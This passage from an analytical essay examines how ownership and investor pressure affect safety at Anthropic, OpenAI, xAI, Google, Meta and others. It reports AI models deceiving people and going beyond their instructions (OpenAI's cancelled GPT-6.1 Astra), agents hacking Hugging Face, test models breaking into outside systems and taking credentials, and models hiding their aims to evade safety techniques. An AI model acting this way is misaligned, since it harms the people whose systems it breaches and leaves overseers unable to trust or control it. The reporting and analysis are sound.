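Because OpenAI isn't listed, it doesn't publish accounts as detailed as Anthropic's. In November 2025, Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and a few months later the company gave investors a lower spending target. On either figure, OpenAI will have to persuade private or public investors to fund several more years of growth. Stein's theory predicts the most pressure on companies in that position, listed or not.

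### SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in 2023 and merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. xAI started as a Nevada benefit corporation, a status similar to a Delaware PBC, but had dropped that status by May 2024, and no foundation or trust had the power to object.

SpaceX has two classes of voting shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Class A shares, which it sold to the public, have one vote each. Class B shares have ten votes each, and their holders elect a majority of the board as a separate group. Musk chooses that majority as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, and the remaining directors as long as he holds most of the votes in both classes combined.

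Shares with ten votes let a founder keep control with a small part of the company. Suppose one person owns all the ten-vote shares, and they make up a fraction *f* of the total. That person has a majority when

*10f > 1 − f*

which is true once *f* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. The founder could therefore sell most of a large stake and still outvote everyone else. Unlike the founders' share at Anthropic, though, ten-vote shares lose some of their power each time the company issues more ordinary voting shares.

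Musk's control means that shareholders can't force SpaceX to rush a model or to be careful with it. Anthropic's founders share some of their power with a trust, and OpenAI's managers answer to a foundation with a safety committee, but Musk is SpaceX's founder, chief executive, chair and controlling shareholder. Like Anthropic, SpaceX can use Nasdaq's exemption from some rules on independent directors.

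SpaceX raised $75 billion from its listing and also earns money from rocket launches and satellite internet, so xAI no longer has to raise its own funds. But xAI's projects now compete with rockets and satellites for the same money, and Musk decides how to divide it.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been listed since 2004. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of the votes in 2025, mostly through shares with ten votes each. Together they can decide who sits on the board, although neither has run the company since 2019. Alphabet's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has no separate owner or legal protection for its mission. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

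Each Microsoft share carries one vote, and no shareholder controls the company. The largest holders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, each with less than a tenth of the shares. Microsoft is the only leading American AI company where ordinary shareholders could replace the whole board. It also invests in two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares, so he can outvote all the other shareholders combined on safety and spending.

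Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft can pay for much of their AI development with profits from advertising, software and cloud computing. In 2025, Alphabet took in about $165 billion in cash from its operations and spent about $91 billion on buildings and equipment. Meta took in $116 billion and spent about $70 billion. In the year to June 2025, Microsoft took in $136 billion and spent about $65 billion.

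Even this much cash may not be enough for long. In October 2026, Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to expand its AI business, according to KSL. Selling non-voting shares would let Meta raise money without reducing Zuckerberg's control. Libbey (2026) argues in *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote* that shareholders should have a say.

### Chinese developers with and without investors

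DeepSeek, which publishes some of the most capable free models, started without venture capital. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, set it up in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded. In its early years, no outside investor could press the company to launch a product or earn a profit. It still isn't a mission-locked firm, since Liang could change its aims whenever he liked and the Chinese government can influence it by means other than share ownership.

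Zhipu is a better example than DeepSeek of a Chinese AI company that depends on investors. It had revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) in 2024 and lost more than nine times that amount. It took money from venture funds, large technology companies and state-backed investors, then listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The listing raised about $560 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic raised ten months later.

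### The companies compared

The last column is a rough judgment of how soon each company would have to change its plans if investors stopped providing money.

| Company | Listed? | Who elects the board | What limits investors' power | Need for outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since November 2026 | The trust elects three directors, and a fourth with the consent of a committee; the founders' votes decide the other three | PBC duty, the trust, the founders' share and non-voting shares | Low for the next year; higher later if revenue doesn't keep growing |
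| OpenAI | No; planned for the first half of 2027 | The OpenAI Foundation | PBC duty, the foundation, and safety conditions from two attorneys general | High: large losses and an unfinished funding round |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Yes, since June 2026 | Musk | Musk's ten-vote shares | Moderate: $75 billion from the listing, plus income from other businesses |
| Alphabet (Google) | Yes | Page and Brin, if they vote together | The founders' ten-vote shares | Low: large profits from other businesses |
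| Microsoft | Yes | Ordinary shareholders | Only general company law | Low: large profits from other businesses |
| Meta | Yes | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares | Low to moderate: large profits, but a possible $95 billion share sale |
| DeepSeek | No | Liang | Liang's control | Low in its early years, when High-Flyer paid |

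## Has financial pressure changed how AI companies handle safety?

AI companies have sometimes given up income for the sake of safety, and they have also weakened safety promises that could have cost them money. There is little public evidence that investors caused either. Cancelled releases and rewritten policies are documented, but outsiders can rarely check a company's stated reasons for them. Accusations by former employees are allegations unless a court or an independent investigator has confirmed them.

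### The model OpenAI cancelled

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The cancellation is documented, but Jain's explanation is a company statement. It is believable because OpenAI had little to gain from telling customers that its model deceived people.

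OpenAI gave up a valuable product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that month, so it still had new products to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

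The decision may also have been good business. Few companies want to use deceptive software that exceeds its limits, so an investor might also have wanted the model cancelled. A model that customers liked but that endangered other people would be a harder test of whether financial pressure affects safety decisions.

OpenAI also slowed its AI development after its own agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to TechSpot. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company gave no date for resuming its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The delay could be expensive because OpenAI has to keep paying for its computers. But the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies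 that didn't slow down, so OpenAI may have been trying to avoid action that would hurt it more.

### Restricted releases and a lost contract at Anthropic

Anthropic chose to restrict access to its Mythos model, which could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks without human guidance for as little as $50 per run. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists it among the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds.

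Anthropic lost a contract in a dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The Pentagon also labelled the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

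This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up income to keep a limit it has set, but not that its limits are strict enough. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, criticised the company's military work, including a reported link to an attack on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

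Google doesn't seem to have announced a cancellation like OpenAI's. That may mean that it took fewer precautions, that its models needed fewer, or that it delayed them without saying so.

### Did OpenAI postpone its listing for safety?

On September 12, Sam Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He mentioned the work that safety and alignment would require, and said he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). The postponement is documented, but the reason for it is the company's own account.

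Altman gave this reason before the press reported that investors were less interested than OpenAI had hoped, so he didn't invent it to explain those reports. But OpenAI may have known about the weak demand before reporters did. By December it had raised little more than a third of what it had hoped for in September. A listing would also have required it to publish detailed accounts of its very large losses. Safety may have played a part, but OpenAI had enough financial reasons to wait even if it didn't.

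The postponement doesn't by itself make any model safer, and OpenAI still has to persuade private investors to fund its growth.

Altman's remark still implies that safety work would be harder at a listed company. Amodei evidently saw this differently. He warned on the same day that AI development needed to slow down, and Anthropic listed two months later.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The clearest evidence of weaker safety promises is in the companies' published policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's safety framework as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable. If a model in training became too capable for Anthropic's existing security, the company would pause training until it had improved that security.

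*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed Anthropic's general promise and changed the role of competitors.

| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready | How competitors affect the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It pauses | It may loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe |
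| 2.2, May 2025 | It pauses training or withdraws the model if temporary measures aren't enough | It may lower its safeguards if a competitor is about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones |
| 3.4, July 2026 | It may pause, but makes no general promise | It must delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if its safeguards fall short when all relevant competitors have strong ones |

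Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets conditions for a compulsory delay that are hard to meet. It counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI research by such models is dramatically speeding up progress. Suppose Anthropic builds one while three competitors are close behind, two with strong safeguards and one without. Neither condition would require Anthropic to delay, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors have strong safeguards.

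In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compare Anthropic's old and new safety policies. They find that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if a competitor was careless. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and must strengthen them only if its competitors are careful or far behind. They also note that the old policy required protection against theft by a foreign state for more dangerous models, while the new one only recommends it for the whole industry.

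Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Slashdot reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. None of these statements mentions investors. Anthropic also wasn't short of cash at the time, since it took in more than it spent in the first half of 2026.

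*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. The 2025 version shows that this is true. But Williams and Freund say that many people believed the promise was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments and now expect it to do little for safety that would interfere with its business plans.

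The old promise had a weakness too. Admitting that a model was dangerous could trigger a costly pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. The new policy reduces that incentive and requires a report on the models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards, and in April 2026 it let its trust demand an outside review of a report. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer an honest, weaker promise to one that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

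Their argument is reasonable, but if a company with several months of spare cash and a legal duty to consider the public wouldn't have paused, the original promise protected the public less than it seemed to.

### Other companies made similar changes

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and said it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It also promised to keep its safeguards "more protective".

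OpenAI's later changes went in the other direction, at least for hacking. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. After the Hugging Face attack, it said the original December 2023 version was obsolete for models that can hack on their own, and announced stricter controls. A company may therefore loosen one part of its policy and tighten another.

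By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause even if their competitors did not, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google and Meta were publicly traded and could pay for much of their AI work with advertising revenue, while Anthropic and OpenAI were privately held and OpenAI depended heavily on new investment. Neither a stock market listing nor a shortage of money can explain why all four made similar changes. Competition is a more likely explanation, because all four faced it.

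Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support a pause under some conditions. OpenAI wants global standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. All three would pause only after competitors in several countries, including China, had accepted the same terms and allowed others to check their compliance. Until that happens, the companies give up nothing by making these statements.

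### Did OpenAI and Google rush their safety checks?

According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, but a few days may not be long enough to discover how people can misuse a new model.

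A few weeks later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its standard model, because the updated model agreed with users far too readily. Days earlier, an employee had boasted that the company had never shipped an update to that model so quickly. The speed and the withdrawal are documented, but nobody has shown that slower testing would have caught the problem.

Google released its flagship model that spring several weeks before publishing a safety report, and the first report contained little detail. Google said it considered the release experimental. Its parent company earned large profits from other businesses, so Google can't have urgently needed cash, but it may still have felt pressure to catch up with OpenAI.

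In a court brief in April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees argued that the company would have even more reason to cut corners on safety if it completed its planned ownership restructuring. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 on different terms that kept its foundation in control. Its actions since then are mixed evidence for the employees' prediction. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but it also dismissed three safety researchers.

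### The dismissals at OpenAI and the lawsuit against xAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

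The dismissals are documented, but the motive is disputed. Even if the researchers are right, their account doesn't show that investors wanted them fired. The researchers also fear that the company's messages about the firings have discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly. If they are right about that, the case could still affect safety, and investors would find it harder to learn about dangers inside the company.

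Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court in June 2026, days before SpaceX listed its shares. Kim says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. He had warned that Grok might encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. In the complaint, he argues that he was proved right when Grok posted extremely hateful content and compared itself to Hitler. The companies had not commented when the report appeared.

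When Kim left xAI in September 2025, it had not yet merged with SpaceX. It was an unlisted company, controlled by its founder, and had to raise its own money. Even if Kim's allegations are true, they can't be evidence that the later stock market listing made xAI careless.

### How do safety ratings compare with ownership?

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies on 37 measures of their safety practices, using evidence available by June 3, 2026. The ownership column shows each company's status on that date, when neither Anthropic nor SpaceX had gone public.

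| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 | Ownership | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Unlisted PBC with a trust | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Unlisted PBC controlled by a foundation | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Part of a listed company | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Listed | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D− | 0.88 | Listed | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | Part of a listed company | No |
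| xAI | F | 0.65 | Part of an unlisted company | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Unlisted | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Unlisted, with venture funding | No |

The four listed companies scored almost the same on average (1.27) as the five unlisted ones (1.28). But the unlisted group contains both extremes. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two with a trust or a foundation, averaged 2.47, while the other three averaged 0.48.

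A random ranking would put those two companies in the top two places one time in 36. That is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a trust or a foundation makes a company safer. People who worried about the dangers of AI founded both companies, and that worry could explain both their unusual structures and their safety work. Company structure is also one of the 37 measures used in the grades, so a trust or a foundation can raise a company's score without preventing any harm.

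The ratings also reward openness. Ten of the measures concern sharing information, including whether the company answered the Institute's survey. The five companies that did have the five highest scores. A careful company that discloses little could score lower than a careless one that publishes a lot. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also stresses that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs.

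Comparing each company with its own earlier grade would remove some of these differences. Zhipu listed in January 2026, between the last two editions, and its grade fell from D to D−. But DeepSeek's grade fell further, from D to F, though it stayed unlisted, and Meta's rose from D to D+ while it was listed throughout. One new listing is too few to separate the effect of listing from everything else that happened to Zhipu.

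The Institute isn't neutral either. It says it publishes the ratings to counter competitive pressures that "may reward profits over safety" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Its criticisms can still be useful when they are specific. For example, it found that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted. Under financial pressure, those arrangements would leave the decision with people who also have to meet their company's revenue goals.

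### What Anthropic tells its investors

In the prospectus it published in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic's shareholders therefore had notice of the danger when they bought, but the warnings don't prove that the company is unusually careful. Companies have to disclose major risks before they sell shares, and doing so also protects them from lawsuits.

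Anthropic warns that a catastrophe could do more harm than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover. Even a company as valuable as Anthropic therefore has too little financial reason to prevent the worst disasters, which closely matches Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

Investors may also have trouble observing safety work at AI companies. Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. They have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their aims, so the company says it may become less able to measure how well they behave. If Anthropic's own researchers can't always tell whether a model is safe, shareholders are even less likely to notice a cut in safety work. Stein's theory predicts that managers will be tempted to make hidden cuts under these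 conditions.

In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over one of its safety commitments could damage its reputation, whatever the courts decide, and lead customers to delay purchases or buy nothing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledges that safety goals can require sacrifices and conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Investors cannot tell from either statement how much profit the company would give up if safety and commercial priorities conflicted in the future.

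By December 5, 2026, Anthropic had been listed for only 16 days, too short a time to compare its safety practices before and after the listing. Its risk reports, which began in February 2026, could eventually make that comparison possible. But Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause that February. If it was already preparing to list, February would be a poor baseline, because any effect of the coming listing on that decision would be counted in the "before" period.

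## Which findings from other industries apply to AI?

AI companies' record is too short to show how a stock market listing or a shortage of money affects their safety, so most of the evidence has to come from older industries. That evidence applies only where AI resembles those industries. AI lacks much of what seems to have kept reactor owners careful. It is closer to coal mining or generic drugs, because in all three, neglect of safety is hard to see and seldom stops a company from selling its product. Competition can also rush an AI company even when its investors are patient.

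| Question | Other industries | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does an accident stop revenue? | Usually at a reactor, less often at a coal mine | Rarely so far |
| Can outsiders measure safety? | Fairly well at coal mines, hardly at all for generic drugs | Hardly at all, and developers struggle too |
| Must the firm pay, and can it? | Small Texas oil producers often couldn't | Yes for ordinary harm, no for a catastrophe |
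| Who gets hurt? | Mostly passengers at airlines, neighbours at polluting plants | Customers and strangers |
| Do small accidents warn of big ones? | Often in aviation, but not at BP's Texas City refinery | Near misses are known, but nobody knows how much they predict |
| Does a regulator inspect? | At least four times a year at underground coal mines | The US government gets early access to some models |

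### Accidents that don't stop sales

A reactor owner who neglects a valve can lose months of electricity sales, but an AI company can often keep selling by replacing a faulty model with the previous version, as OpenAI did after its GPT-4o update. OpenAI also kept selling its models after its agents hacked Hugging Face, though it slowed some of its training. The main exception is the American government's order to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5, which shows that officials can take a model off the market within days.

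Suppose 30 days of extra testing costs a company a quarter of its revenue for that month, or 7.5 days of full revenue. If an accident would close the whole business for a year, the testing pays for itself when it cuts the chance of that accident by about 2 percentage points. But if an accident would only take the new model off sale for 30 days, the testing costs as much as the accident, so it could break even only by preventing an accident that was otherwise certain.

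Customers can punish a company even if regulators don't. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its computing bills stay fixed. This gives the company equally good reasons to avoid failures that customers would notice, such as an agent deleting their files, and to release models no later than its competitors do.

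### Harm to strangers

Many AI failures hurt people who never bought the product. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had broken into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model found a password, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

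These near misses may be as useful as the aviation incidents that Rose counted, because they reveal a danger before it kills anyone. But a low rate of everyday errors could mislead, as the low injury rate did at Texas City. A model that rarely gives a customer a wrong answer might still help someone make a weapon. Nobody has enough data to say how closely everyday errors are related to the worst kind of accident, since none of that kind has happened.

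Customers have some protection because Anthropic has agreed to uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. People who aren't customers have no such contract and must rely on the courts.

### What the law makes AI companies pay for

Liability law for AI is still unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling on what a chatbot's developer owes its users. Someone harmed by another person's use of AI would have a harder case. For example, the victim of a cyberattack that a criminal planned with AI might have to prove that the developer was careless and that this carelessness,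 not only the criminal's choice, caused the loss.

European law is becoming stricter. A revised EU directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving that its maker was careless, if the product reaches the market after December 9, 2026. But the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses, and in 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

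Fines are small relative to AI companies' revenue. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

### What insurers will cover

Until recently, ordinary business insurance often covered harm from AI because nothing in the policy excluded it. Insurers call this "silent AI", and such cover is ending, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and reputational harms such as libel. By September the exclusions were on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's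 generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

Insurers have little past data on AI, and one AI failure can affect many clients at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million and almost never more than $130 million. If all the clients use the same AI model, and it fails for either all of them or none, the average payout is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

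The exclusions may not last in their present form. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, reported "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI risks. But Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, argues that they keep insurers in the market, because an insurer that can't exclude a risk may refuse the customer altogether (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

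These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, which could help safety if those businesses demand better products from developers. For developers, the problem is the size of the potential losses. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers, and that sum is tiny compared with the possible losses from the catastrophes the company warns about.

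### Do regulators inspect AI models?

The US government oversees AI much less closely than nuclear reactors, whose regulator can close an unsafe plant. An executive order from June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days of access to certain AI models before developers release them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

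Investors may have helped shorten the period. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant, Craig McDonogh, who says President Trump put off signing the stricter draft after the industry and the venture capitalist David Sacks objected. If he is right, investors can affect safety without pressuring any particular company.

### How a race can make everyone careless

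Competition would exist even if AI companies had no investors. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a model of it in which nobody earns a profit. Several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Team *i* has a capability *cᵢ* and chooses a level of safety *sᵢ* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest

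*cᵢ − sᵢ*

wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability *1 − sᵢ*.

A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing slightly less than *s − Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s − Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *(1 − e)s*. The second team therefore holds back as long as

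*s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s*, which means *s ≤ Δ/e*

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *Δ/e*, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1 (full safety). With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, it can be completely safe without losing.

Extra teams make a narrow lead more likely. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is *1/(n + 1)*. At maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

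Armstrong and his co-authors also concluded that information can increase the danger. If the two teams in that example knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 50%. Publishing how capable a model is could therefore have a different effect from publishing how safe it is.

### Why a mission may not be enough

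Non-profit status gives no special protection in this model, because the teams aren't hurrying for profit. A mission could even make matters worse if it leads a company to believe that no one else can be trusted with powerful AI, since that belief raises *e*.

A company that cared only about preventing disaster might cut corners too. Suppose it wants to release a model that is 90% safe, but a careless rival would then win the race with one that is 60% safe. If the company can win by lowering its own standard to 70%, it reduces the chance of disaster from 40% to 30%. But the rival may then lower its standard to 50%, and both end up less safe than they intended. Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its general promise to pause.

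Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of AI research dramatically accelerated by AI, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic would then count as having a highly capable model, but whether it had to delay would still depend on its competitors.

### Is AI really a race of this kind?

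The model's harshest results depend on there being a single winner. So far, several companies have sold advanced AI models at the same time, and they compete partly on price. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A company that comes second for a few months can still earn a lot. However, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI, so it seems to believe that falling behind could become permanent.

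The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but customers may reject an unreliable AI model, as they might have rejected the one OpenAI cancelled. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust one another and lose little if a rival breaks its word. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warn in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to hurry.

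Regulators have a more limited role in other models. *To Regulate or Not* (Han et al., 2020) simulates developers who, over many rounds, copy whichever strategy is most successful. Penalties for unsafe development helped in some conditions, but where the risk of disaster was low they mainly slowed useful innovation. None of these models can be used to estimate the actual chance of a disaster. They are most useful for showing what would make a careful company give in to pressure to cut back on safety.

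### Separating investors from competitors

If investor pressure weakens safety, companies should cut safety work before they raise money or report profits. Competition should instead make companies hurry when a rival is about to release something better, whoever owns them. Four companies with different kinds of financing have all weakened their promises to pause, which fits competition better. Mowshowitz also interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will, on its own initiative, let outside evaluators work inside it, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

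Venture funds can still make the race worse by financing new teams. But a shareholder with equal stakes in every leading company would have little reason to care which one won, so *e* would be close to 0. In the model, such an owner would want every team to be safe. Amazon and Google are developing their own AI, but each also owns a large stake in Anthropic, so they have some reason to want it to do well. However, their shares give them almost no votes.

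### The case that listing will help

Anthropic's listing has let outsiders read the agreement that governs its trust and see its detailed accounts, which they couldn't do before. Mines became safer after their owners had to report serious violations to investors, which suggests that such disclosure can change behaviour. Shareholders can also sue over a seriously misleading statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

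A listing also raises money that could pay for precautions. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries fell when companies received extra cash, and Anthropic's listing raised far more than the company needs to cover a short delay.

Finally, a valuable company has a lot to lose. With Anthropic valued at $1.6 trillion, a measure that cut the chance of losing the whole company by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $1.6 billion on average to its shareholders. But this incentive depends on a company's size, not on whether it is listed. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion while it was unlisted, so its owners had a similar reason to be careful.

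### The case that it won't

If the accident would do $10 trillion of harm, the same measure would be worth $10 billion to society. Anthropic's shareholders would still gain only $1.6 billion, so they would refuse to pay $2 billion for it. Neither more disclosure nor a lower cost of capital would close that gap, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem on a very large scale.

Disclosure also works only if someone can check it. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has vouched for the prospectus's accuracy. Federal inspectors issue a mine's citations, but most of what investors know about an AI model's safety comes from the company that sells it. Managers could therefore still make the hidden cuts that Stein described.

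Investors may also see caution as a weakness. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that analysts could call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful model first. Anthropic warned that delaying or withholding a model could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

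Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, raises a different objection, that a prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would cover harm to workers and the public. Lawsuits could discourage such disclosure, since Anthropic has warned investors that people may use its statements about AI risks against it in court.

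Listing therefore seems most likely to help with harms that people can trace to the company and that it could afford to pay for. It gives much less protection against a catastrophe.

### What a 90-day delay would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's filings make it possible to estimate whether it could afford to wait. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, and its contracts, mostly for computing, require payments of about $17.4 billion every 90 days over the next year. At the end of September, before the listing, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan.

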